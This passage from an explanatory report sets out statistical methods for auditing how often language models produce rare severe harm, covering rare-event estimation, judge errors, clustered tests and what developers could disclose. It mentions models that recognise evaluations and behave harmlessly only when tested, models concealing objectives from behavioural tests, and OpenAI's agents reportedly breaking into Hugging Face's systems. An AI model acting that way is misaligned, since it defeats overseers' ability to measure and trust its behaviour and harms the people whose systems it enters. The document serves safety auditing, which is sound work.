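Sampling 10,000 responses to every query is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing responses from an altered model that produces harm more often, then correcting for the alteration. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models give response *y*, and *h*(*y*) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, then:

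$$e(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\,h(y)\right]$$

Suppose half of the altered model's responses are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated elicitation probability is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. If the developer had instead sampled the original model 500 times, it would usually have seen no harmful responses.

Angell and colleagues report that this method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The comparison left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harm, so it provides little evidence about the rarest failures. One estimate for Phi-4 is five in a trillion, which 10,000 samples could not check. The method can also miss a kind of harm that the altered model rarely produces. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor usually has to rely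 on the developer to run it.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, report a larger reduction in rollouts on one model, Qwen 3 4B. They measured harm in a series of models between the original and a less safe variant, then extrapolated the trend back to the original. The thirtyfold reduction applies to sorting prompts into those that failed at least once in 100,000 tries and those that never did. An auditor who needs each prompt's actual failure rate cannot assume the same reduction.

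### Predicting many tries from a few

A developer that has tried each prompt 100 times may want to know how likely each one is to produce at least one failure in 1,000 tries. Using a prompt's observed failure rate as *e* in 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>1,000</sup> wrongly treats a prompt with no failures in 100 tries as perfectly safe. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of producing no failures in 100 tries, but a 63% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

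*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error with a three-step method called SABER. Jones and colleagues forecast how the worst case grows as users send more prompts, while SABER forecasts how the share of prompts that cause a failure grows as users repeat each prompt.

1. Count the failures for each prompt, *k* out of *m* tries.
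2. Assume that elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution, and find the *a* and *b* that make the observed counts most likely. With B for the beta function, the probability of *k* failures is:

$$\binom{m}{k}\frac{B(k+a,\;m-k+b)}{B(a,b)}$$

3. Extend the observed share of failed prompts from *m* tries to a larger number, *M*:

$$R_M \approx 1-(1-R_m)\left(\frac{m}{M}\right)^a$$

The last formula works because, under a beta distribution, the share of prompts that have not yet failed shrinks roughly in proportion to *M*<sup>−*a*</sup>. In the earlier example, *a* is 0.1 and 22% of prompts fail within 100 tries. The formula predicts that 38% will fail within 1,000 tries, close to the exact figure of 37%.

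The parameter *a* describes how many prompts have elicitation probabilities close to zero. These prompts fail only after many tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves the more general result that the average success rate over many tries follows a power law if and only if the distribution of single-try success rates follows a power law near zero.

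#### How accurate are the predictions?

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful queries, with three automated attack methods, two target models and two judges. They used 100 tries per query to predict the share of queries for which at least one of 1,000 tries would succeed. The average error across the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. SABER's largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

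They also found that which attack works best can change as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing the letters of a prompt succeeded less often on the first try than using a model trained to write attacks, but more often by the 15th.

These results are encouraging for attacks that usually succeed. The true success rate after 1,000 tries was at least 72% in every combination, so the experiments do not show how well SABER predicts rare harm. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous error for an auditor. Feng and colleagues also checked each prediction on the same queries they had used to make it. If an auditor applied the prediction to new queries of the same kind, having sampled only 159 queries would add a standard error of about 3 percentage points when the true rate is 80%.

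*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also fits a beta distribution to counts. It explains why an outsider should not simply extend a published curve of success rates against numbers of tries. The points on such a curve come from the same responses, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much more precise than others. The early part of the curve may also follow a trend that later fades. In the paper's tests, straight lines fitted to the logarithms often predicted success rates above 100%.

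Kazdan and colleagues concede that their prediction may never reach the true value, even with unlimited tries on each prompt, because the real distribution may not be a beta. For example, it would not be a beta if some prompts could never fail. Under the beta distribution in the example, about 69% of prompts fail within a million tries. If every prompt with an elicitation probability below one in 10,000 were instead completely safe, the results of 100 tries would look almost the same, but the share of failed prompts would never rise above about 48%. Feng and colleagues offer a version of their model with an extra parameter for prompts that never fail, but a few tries per prompt provide little evidence about that parameter's value.

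The tries must also be independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, and could exceed the upper limit of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

An outsider could repeat the calculation from a table showing how many prompts failed 0 times, once, twice and so on, so the developer would not have to publish any prompts or responses. For 100 tries per prompt, this table has at most 101 entries, however many prompts the developer tested.

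### Bounding the number of tries before harm

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many times a model must respond to a prompt to produce its first unsafe response. Their method gives a lower bound on this number for each prompt. A bound of 50 is correct if the first unsafe response is the 50th or later. They aim for the bounds to be correct for at least 90% of future prompts.

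The method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to correct the output of any predictive model.

1. Train a model to predict from a prompt's text how many tries it will take to fail.
2. For a separate set of calibration prompts, decide in advance how many responses to sample for each. Record when the first unsafe response appears, or that none has appeared by the limit.
3. For each possible level of caution, estimate how often the predicted bounds would be too high. Prompts that had a small chance of being sampled for long enough get more weight, to make up for similar prompts that were not.
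4. Choose the least cautious level that keeps the estimated share of errors at or below 10%, while every more cautious level also does so.

The guarantee holds even if the predictive model is inaccurate, although the bounds are then less informative. Responses to the same prompt do not have to be independent, so the method could cover an attacker who adapts between tries, provided the calibration data include the same kind of attack.

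The guarantee includes a margin for sampling error, which grows with the largest weight. With 20,000 calibration prompts and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the margin is about 3 percentage points if all the weights are 1. If the largest weight is 10, the margin is about 18 points, so a target of 90% guarantees only about 72%.

In practice the method did better than that. Davidov and colleagues tested it by having a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, complete 99,442 sentence openings and using a classifier to flag toxic completions. Their bounds were correct for close to 90% of test prompts at every sampling budget, and larger budgets gave higher, more useful bounds. A simpler way of dividing the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. The experiment took about 30 million responses.

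For severe harm, the main weakness is that the 90% is an average over prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that an auditor cannot pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds are correct. The remaining 10% of prompts could all fail on the first try.

The three distributions with an average rate of 1% show that a high bound can mislead. If a developer used a single bound for all prompts, the highest correct value at 90% coverage would be 11 tries when all prompts are alike and 18 under the beta distribution. When 1% of prompts always fail, there is no highest correct value, because the other 99% never fail. This case would look the safest, although it is the only one in which some prompts produce harm every time.

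### What an outsider needs for each method

| Method | What the developer must provide | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harmful responses | Failure rate and number of tests | Users repeat dangerous prompts more often than safe ones |
| Limits on the share of prompts that fail | Failure rate and number of tests | Attackers adapt between tries |
| Narrower limits from two tries | The above, plus the share of prompts that fail both times | Too few double failures to measure the share |
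| SABER | Number of prompts with each count of failures, and tries per prompt | The beta distribution does not fit, or attackers adapt |
| Importance sampling | Estimated elicitation probabilities, or the model's weights | The altered model rarely shows some kinds of harm |
| Bounds on tries before harm | The calibrated predictor, target coverage, number of calibration prompts and largest weight | The auditor applies the guarantee to selected prompts |

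All six also depend on the test prompts resembling those in deployment and on the scorer recognising harm correctly.

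## Correcting for dependent tests, scoring errors and unrepresentative prompts

The 0.15% bound for 2,000 tests with no harmful responses depends on independent tests, an error-free scorer and representative prompts. An auditor who knows how badly an evaluation violates these conditions can usually calculate at least a rough corrected bound.

### Tests that share a template

Suppose the developer wrote 100 prompt templates and tested 20 variants of each. If the model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the others too, so a 20th variant adds less information than a new template would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes are within a template. It is 0 if the outcomes of two variants of one template are no more alike than those of any two prompts, and 1 if all variants of a template have the same outcome.

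If σ² is the variance of a single outcome, the number of harmful responses among *m* variants of one template has the variance:

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which equals 1 for independent tests. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective sample size. For a correlation of 0.3:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2000}{1+19\times0.3} \approx 299$$

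The zero-event formula gives an upper bound of 1.0% for 299 clean tests, nearly seven times the original bound. Other correlations give the following results.

| Correlation within a template | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.037 | 1,174 | 0.25% |
| 0.3 | 299 | 1.0% |
| 0.74 | 133 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

The values 0.037, for coding tasks from the same software repository, and 0.74, for variants of the same maths template, come from Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Qiu also drew repeated samples of 100 maths problems. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when every problem came from a different template, but 51% of the time when each sample had ten variants of each of ten templates. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, had a design much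 like the example, with 120 prompts answered 20 times each. Its correlation was 0.258, so its 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

None of these correlations is about severe harm, and an auditor cannot estimate one from a clean set of tests, because 2,000 identical outcomes have no variation. The auditor has to use a value from elsewhere, perhaps from milder harms or another model. If no such value is available, the auditor can use the bottom row of the table, which counts templates instead of tests. That bound holds for any correlation, provided the developer chose the templates independently.

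#### Why the formula is approximate

The design effect describes how much a count varies, but the upper bound depends on the chance that the count is exactly zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore calls putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula a heuristic. A correlation of 0.3 is compatible with several ways of spreading risk across templates, and each gives a different bound.

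| How risk varies between templates | Upper bound after 2,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| A few templates always produce harm, and the rest share a small risk | 0.21% |
| Beta distribution | 0.52% |
| A few templates produce harm about 30% of the time, and the rest never do | 0.9% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes for this correlation, so the heuristic's 1.0% is slightly too cautious here. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which gives the middle row. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods on simulated clustered questions, and only a Bayesian version of this model gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

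An auditor also needs to know what the developer counted as one test. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. An auditor can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but not the rate of harm per response.

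### Harmful responses that the scorer misses

Suppose a second model judges the responses. Let *s* be this judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it flags, and let *f* be its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless responses it flags. If *p* is the true rate of harm, the rate of flags is:

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

The second equation is the Rogan-Gladen correction (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

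If the judge flags nothing in 2,000 tests, the upper bound on the rate of flags is 0.15%. The true rate of harm is at most 0.15% divided by *s*, the share of harmful responses the judge catches. If the judge catches 70% of them, the bound rises to 0.21%. False alarms cannot invalidate this bound, because they only add flags.

#### How many harms do judges miss?

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scoring methods on 1,040 responses from two older Llama models under attack. A researcher had labelled 48 of the responses as harmful. The table below shows how four of the methods performed, and its last column applies each method's sensitivity to the example.

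| Scoring method | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | Bound if it flags none of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.16% |
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 0.18% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.27% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.55% |

The labels came from one person, and Wan and colleagues do not treat them as ground truth. Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as harm. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for it.

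The sensitivity is also an estimate. Suppose the developer had tested its judge on only 20 known harmful responses and the judge caught 14. To stay at 95% confidence overall, the auditor can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the sensitivity and 2.5% for the rate of flags. The sensitivity could then be as low as 46% and the rate of flags as high as 0.18%, so the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.40%. If the judge had caught 140 of 200, the bound would be 0.29%.

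Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged responses is much less efficient when harm is rare. If people reread 200 of them and find no harm, up to 1.5% of unflagged responses could still be harmful, by the rule of three.

#### False alarms

Once the judge has flagged something, false alarms become the larger problem. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% flags 10 of the 2,000 responses. It would flag about 10 even if none were harmful, so the corrected estimate is zero. But if its false-alarm rate were actually 0.4%, the estimate would be 0.14%. To measure the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 5,000 harmless responses, more than the evaluation contains. With 200 such labels, the formula that Lee and colleagues use gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points.

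Certifying a low rate of harm is difficult even when the judge's accuracy is known. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the harm rate into a limit on the flag rate. With the judge above, a 0.1% limit on harm becomes a 0.57% limit on flags, while a perfectly safe model would be flagged 0.50% of the time. The standard error of the flag rate in 2,000 tests is about 0.16 percentage points, so that many tests could not reliably distinguish a flag rate of 0.57% from one of 0.50%.

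A developer can avoid most of this by having people check every flagged response, since there are usually few. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did so for 6,642 responses that a judge had flagged, and concluded that false alarms account for part of the apparent success of many published attacks. But checking flagged responses does not reveal harmful responses that the judge missed.

A report of zero flags can also be suspicious. In tests by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 0.6% of harmless responses, so it should flag about 12 of 2,000 responses even from a perfectly safe model. If a developer using it reports none, either someone removed the false alarms by hand or the classifier behaves differently on these responses, in which case its measured sensitivity may not apply either.

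#### When a judge's accuracy does not carry over

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and they caution that length may not be the only cause. If the share of harmful cases a judge recognised also fell from 84% to 18%, the bound for 2,000 clean tests would rise from 0.18% to 0.82%. Recognition also varied with the kind of harm in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), where judges were better at recognising violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

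Having the same model judge an item repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of one item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

### Reporting only the best result

Suppose the true rate of harm is 0.15%, so that a set of 2,000 tests has a 5% chance of being clean. If the developer runs ten independent sets and publishes only the best, the chance of publishing a clean set is:

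$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The stated 95% confidence has fallen to 60%. An auditor who knows that the developer ran ten sets can find the rate at which there is only a 5% chance that at least one set would be clean, which raises the upper bound to 0.26%. The correction is modest because a high rate is unlikely to produce a clean set by chance. If the true rate were 0.5%, a developer would need to run about 16,000 sets of 2,000 tests for an even chance of getting a clean one.

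The same problem affects percentiles. In the example release, the 95% upper bound on the true share of responses above the published 99th percentile is 1.45%. If the developer computed five percentiles and published the one that looked best, the chance that at least one of the five bounds is wrong could be as high as 25%, and the published one's bound is more likely than the others to be wrong. The auditor can compensate by using a 99% bound for each percentile, which raises the bound from 1.45% to 1.65%.

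If the developer could have picked any percentile at all, the auditor needs a limit that holds for every score at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one. With 95% confidence, the true share above any score is no more than the observed share plus:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} \approx 2.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The bound on the share above 4.61 then becomes 3.7%. The limits on the hidden count are unaffected.

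Developers can also choose when to stop testing. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits in which someone recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every result, up to 3,000 results. Only 53.5% of the audits had intervals that all contained the true value. With a method designed for repeated checking, 99.5% did, but the final intervals were wider on average.

The cutoff for counting a response as harmful changes the reported rate systematically, not by chance. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same harm ratings, which ran from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as harmful gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, and counting only ratings of 5 gave 1.3%. Running more tests would not close that gap, and no statistical correction removes the effect of a cutoff that a developer picked after seeing both results.

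### Prompts that differ from those in deployment

Suppose an auditor can sort prompts into types, such as coding questions and medical questions, and that the average elicitation probability within each type is the same in testing and in use. Let *T<sub>j</sub>* be the share of test prompts of type *j*, *D<sub>j</sub>* the share in deployment and *e<sub>j</sub>* the average elicitation probability. If no type is more than *w* times as common in deployment as in the tests, then:

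$$p_{\text{deployment}} = \sum_j \frac{D_j}{T_j}\,T_j e_j \;\le\; w\sum_j T_j e_j = w\,p_{\text{test}}$$

With *w* equal to 5, the bound for the example rises from 0.15% to 0.75%. The true rate reaches 0.75% only if all the harm comes from prompt types that are five times as common in deployment as in testing.

The formula gives only limited support to the argument, sometimes made by developers, that their tests overstate the risk because so many of the prompts are adversarial. If half the test prompts are adversarial and half are ordinary, but 99% of deployment prompts are ordinary, then ordinary prompts are about twice as common in deployment as in the test, and the bound doubles to 0.30%. To lower the bound, the auditor would have to assume that ordinary prompts are less dangerous, which is usually plausible but is not shown by the count of zero.

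To calculate *w*, the auditor needs the number of tests of each type, which a single total doesn't show. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out more generally that an average can erase distinctions that a later inference depends on. The value of *w* may also change after release. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that users change their behaviour and find new uses for a system once it is available.

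If deployment includes a type of prompt that the developer never tested, *w* is infinite and the tests provide no bound. Kaur proves this with an extreme case where all the harm comes from a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the tests but makes up nearly all of deployment. An auditor who can put an upper limit on the share of untested prompts by other means can add that limit to the bound. If at most 1% of deployment prompts are of untested types and the rest match the tests, the rate of harm is at most about 1.15%.

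Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another but less than 0.06 against the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how closely the test prompts resemble those of actual attackers.

The corrections for dependence, missed harms and different prompts roughly multiply. If there are 100 templates with a correlation of 0.3, the judge catches 70% of harmful responses, and *w* is 5, the bound rises from 0.15% to about 7.1%, an almost 50-fold increase.

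### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the leading commercial models also scored well above chance. On some benchmarks, three of the commercial models gave an average probability above 83% that they were looking at an evaluation.

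These models answered a direct question, which does not show that they notice tests unprompted, but there is some evidence that models do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports that the model mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of the records from one alignment test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

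Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that added remarks about being tested to models' written reasoning, or removed them. These changes affected how often models took covert actions in one study, but had at most a small effect on open-weight models' answers in another.

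An auditor can treat a model's recognition of tests as a difference between test prompts and deployment prompts. Suppose the model recognises a share *a* of the tests and always behaves harmlessly in those, and never classifies a deployment prompt as a test. The unrecognised tests make up 1 − *a* of the evaluation but represent all of deployment, so *w* is 1/(1 − *a*).

| Share of tests recognised | Upper bound after 2,000 clean tests |
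|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15% |
| 9% | 0.16% |
| 83% | 0.88% |
| 100% | None |

This calculation assumes that the model is no better at recognising the dangerous tests than the others. It also needs a value for *a*. The share of tests in which a model mentions being tested probably underestimates *a*, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

If the model recognises every test, more tests of the same kind do not help. A model that is always harmless and one that is harmless only when it recognises a test would both pass every time, so no number of clean results changes the relative odds of the two. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formally reaches a similar conclusion for any finite set of behavioural tests, when a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being evaluated. Tests that look more like real use can help, because they reduce *a*.

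### Can behavioural tests verify safety claims?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) extend this reasoning to regulation in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control, and has limited capacity to cause catastrophe. Developers mostly respond with behavioural tests. These can show that a capability is present or put limits on bias, but a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it.

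The proposed remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. Outside verifiers would reproduce the results of a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, an experiment that alters parts of the model to find which cause a behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

One objection is that better behavioural tests, combined with a structured argument for safety, should be enough, as they are in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than about how AI models fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. Another objection is that developers can limit harm through monitoring and restrictions even if the model has bad objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept this, but say that many laws require an answer to a different question.

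They think the strongest objection is that internal evidence may be just as fragile. A classifier could give reproducible results without having found the part of the model that matters. They hope that agreement between three kinds of evidence would make this less likely, and say regulators should ask for narrower claims if a trial fails. False alarms are also a problem when deception is rare. In one study they cite, classifiers caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, such a classifier would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

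Kaur is more optimistic about behavioural tests, provided that they separate safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which experts try to provoke harm, would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. Equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000 would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and measuring them requires a reference model known to be unsafe. If the new model conceals its behaviour better than the reference model, the ninefold figure is too high.

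The impossibility argument is convincing for claims about hidden objectives, but the auditor of the example release is asking about *p*, a rate of observable responses. Behavioural evidence can bound that rate if it comes from deployment or from conditions the model cannot distinguish from deployment. The bound would still not show why the model behaves as it does, or whether it would behave the same way in new circumstances.

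### Faults that a summary reveals or hides

Summary releases show signs of some of these faults but omit most of the quantities needed to correct for them. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave an exact count and denominator for a rate of harm. None of the documents gave the information needed to judge how dependent the tests were.

| Fault | What a summary can reveal | What it hides |
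|---|---|---|
| Dependent tests | The number of templates, or of responses per prompt, if stated | The correlation for severe harm |
| Scoring errors | Fewer flags than the judge's known false alarms would produce | Harmful responses that the judge missed |
| Selective reporting | An unusual percentile, or a cutoff that changed since the last release | Test sets that the developer never mentioned |
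| Different prompts | The categories tested, if listed | Types of prompt that nobody thought to test |
| Recognised tests | How often the model mentioned being tested, if reported | Recognition that the model did not mention |

An auditor with all 2,000 item-level records, rather than just the summary, could check the unflagged responses for missed harms and use the severity scores to estimate how similar variants of a template are. But the records would not include unmentioned test sets or untested types of prompt, and they might not show which tests the model had recognised as tests.

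## Deciding what to ask the developer for

A developer could fill some of the gaps in a summary release with a single number, but it could fill others only by handing over prompts and responses that it has good reasons to keep private. The auditor should therefore start with the requests that would help most in estimating the rate of severe harm while revealing the least private information.

### A ranked list of requests

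| Request | What it adds for the example release | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of tests and of independent groups, such as templates | Shows whether the 0.15% bound holds; with 100 templates it could be as high as 3.0% | Almost nothing |
| 2. Counts above thresholds fixed in advance | Lowers the bound from 1.39% to 0.15% if no score is above 10 | How often the model failed |
| 3. The judge's accuracy on known examples | Raises the bound to 0.21% if the judge catches 70% of harmful responses | The judge's blind spots, if broken down by kind of harm |
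| 4. The largest 50 or 100 scores | Counts above any high threshold, and a rough view of the tail | A short list of numbers |
| 5. The maximum | Lowers the bound to 0.15% if it is below 10 | One number |
| 6. Share of prompts that fail on both of two tries | Whether a few prompts carry most of the risk | Little, but the developer must run new tests |
| 7. Order statistics on either side of a percentile | An interval for the 99th percentile, with no change to the bound on severe harm | Two numbers |
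| 8. All scores without text, labelled by template | Every published statistic, recalculated, and the similarity of scores within templates | The design of the test |
| 9. Full item-level data | Missed harms, unrealistic prompts and near-duplicate tests | Prompts, responses and test conditions |

The number of tests takes priority because the auditor cannot calculate a bound on the rate without it. Information about shared templates and missed harms can only raise the bound, but a bound that ignores either is too low.

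The developer should fix the thresholds for the second request before it sees any results, so that it cannot pick the cutoff that makes its results look best. An auditor can ask for counts above several thresholds. If the example's scores are exponential, the expected counts above 5, 7.5 and 10 are about 13, 1 and 0.1. Much larger counts at the higher thresholds would suggest that the tail is heavier than exponential. If the count above 10 is 3, the upper bound on the rate is 0.39%, and the auditor should next ask to read those three responses.

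The maximum is a poorer substitute for a count. If it is 12, the auditor knows that at least one response was severely harmful, but the other published figures would still be consistent with 18 or more such responses. The 100 largest scores would give the count, and they also include the maximum and the scores on either side of the 99th percentile. An auditor who gets this list can skip requests 5 and 7, though the list is still much too short to establish the shape of the tail.

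For the eighth request, the developer can replace each template with an arbitrary number. The auditor could then see how similar scores from the same template are without learning what any prompt was about.

An auditor does not need to know why a developer refuses to share even the count above 10, because the 1.39% bound already allows for the highest possible count. The auditor may suspect that the count is not zero, since a developer usually gains by publishing a count of zero, but some companies refuse all such requests as a matter of policy.

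### Re-checking a random sample

A developer that will not publish its responses may still let an auditor read some of them. Suppose a judge marked all 2,000 responses in the fuller example release as safe. The auditor reads 300 chosen at random and finds none wrongly marked. By the rule of three, up to 1% of responses could still be wrongly marked, nearly seven times the 0.15% upper limit on the harm rate that the developer's count seemed to support.

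| Responses re-read, with no errors | Most that could be wrongly marked among the 2,000 | Upper bound on the model's rate of harm, without trusting the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 18 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.15% |

Reading every response reduces the middle column to zero, but the last column cannot fall below 0.15% without more tests. If one of the 300 responses had been wrongly marked, the upper bound would be about 1.6%.

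The problem is worse for a large evaluation with a low reported rate. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 coding tasks at level 3 or above. An auditor who read 300 of the others and found nothing wrong could not rule out that the monitor had missed more than 500 cases.

A targeted check can put a much tighter limit on missed harms than a random sample of the same size. Suppose the auditor runs a second judge over all 2,000 responses and reads the 100 it rates most suspicious. If each harm that the first judge missed has an 80% chance of being among those 100, the auditor would overlook a single missed harm 20% of the time and both of two missed harms 4% of the time. An auditor who finds no harm in the 100 can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the first judge missed at most one. If the 100 responses were drawn at random, the limit would be 57.

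The 80% is the weak point because judges tend to share blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a finding that nine language-model judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. By the design-effect formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. An auditor should therefore also read a random sample, which can reveal harms that both judges miss.

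### The case for publishing every item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a position paper from April 2026, argues that evaluators should routinely publish item-level data so that auditors do not have to negotiate for it. Every evaluation already produces this data, but evaluators usually discard it after calculating the averages.

The paper mainly argues that average scores cannot show whether a test measures what it is supposed to. It compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 72 models from after June 2024 on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The newer models generally scored higher. Without individual answers, an outsider cannot tell whether the models had improved, the questions had become too easy or the answers had leaked into the training data. The paper also notes that by 2023 RealToxicityPrompts,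 a test of toxic output, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, yet researchers still used it widely after 2024.

The paper presents OpenEval to show that item-level release is practical. The repository holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. Each entry separates the original item from the text the model received and records the model's settings. An auditor could use these records to find a prompt that the developer had garbled, or one so easy to refuse that passing it was uninformative.

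OpenEval shows that a common format works, but because it draws on widely used benchmarks, it does not test whether a developer could safely publish its own prompts about chemical weapons. The position paper calls for release only where it is legally and ethically feasible.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a format that leaves more choice. Each evaluation has a summary record that lists who ran it and with what settings, marking any unknown settings as missing. The individual results go in an optional companion file. The paper's repository covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The paper illustrates the need for the format with LLaMA 65B, which had reported MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because people used different evaluation software. A developer could adopt the summary record at once and negotiate over the companion file later.

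### What a full release would expose

The responses an auditor of severe harm most needs to read are also the most dangerous to publish. A response that scores above 10 might contain working instructions for a weapon, and the prompt that produced it would give readers a tested way to get more. If the developer removed only those items, the remaining responses would make the model look safer than it is.

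When developers build tests from real conversations, removing names may not be enough to protect users' privacy, since people can often be identified from the details of what they asked.

Developers also worry about trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that outsiders with only ordinary query access have extracted training data from models and trained competing models to imitate them. Thousands of published responses could help someone train such an imitation.

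Once prompts are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then pass the test because they have seen it before. The position paper describes this contamination as a tractable problem. A developer could, for example, publish its prompts only after it stops using them, but then the auditor may not see them until after the developer has decided to deploy the model.

These objections are serious, but they mostly concern text. The number of scores above 10 and a list of the 100 highest scores would not help anyone build a weapon or let a later model memorise the test. The first eight requests are therefore much harder to refuse on these grounds than the ninth. An auditor needs the text mainly to find missed harms and to judge whether the prompts resemble real use, and can do both without publishing it.

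### Inspection without publication

The simplest arrangement is for auditors to read the records at the developer's offices. METR, which evaluates AI models, did this after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days on the investigation and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

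Time may limit such visits as much as secrecy does. If each record takes five minutes to read, three people working eight-hour days could read about 1,700 records in six days. That is most of the example release, but only 3% of OpenAI's 54,218 coding tasks.

#### Committing to a plan in advance

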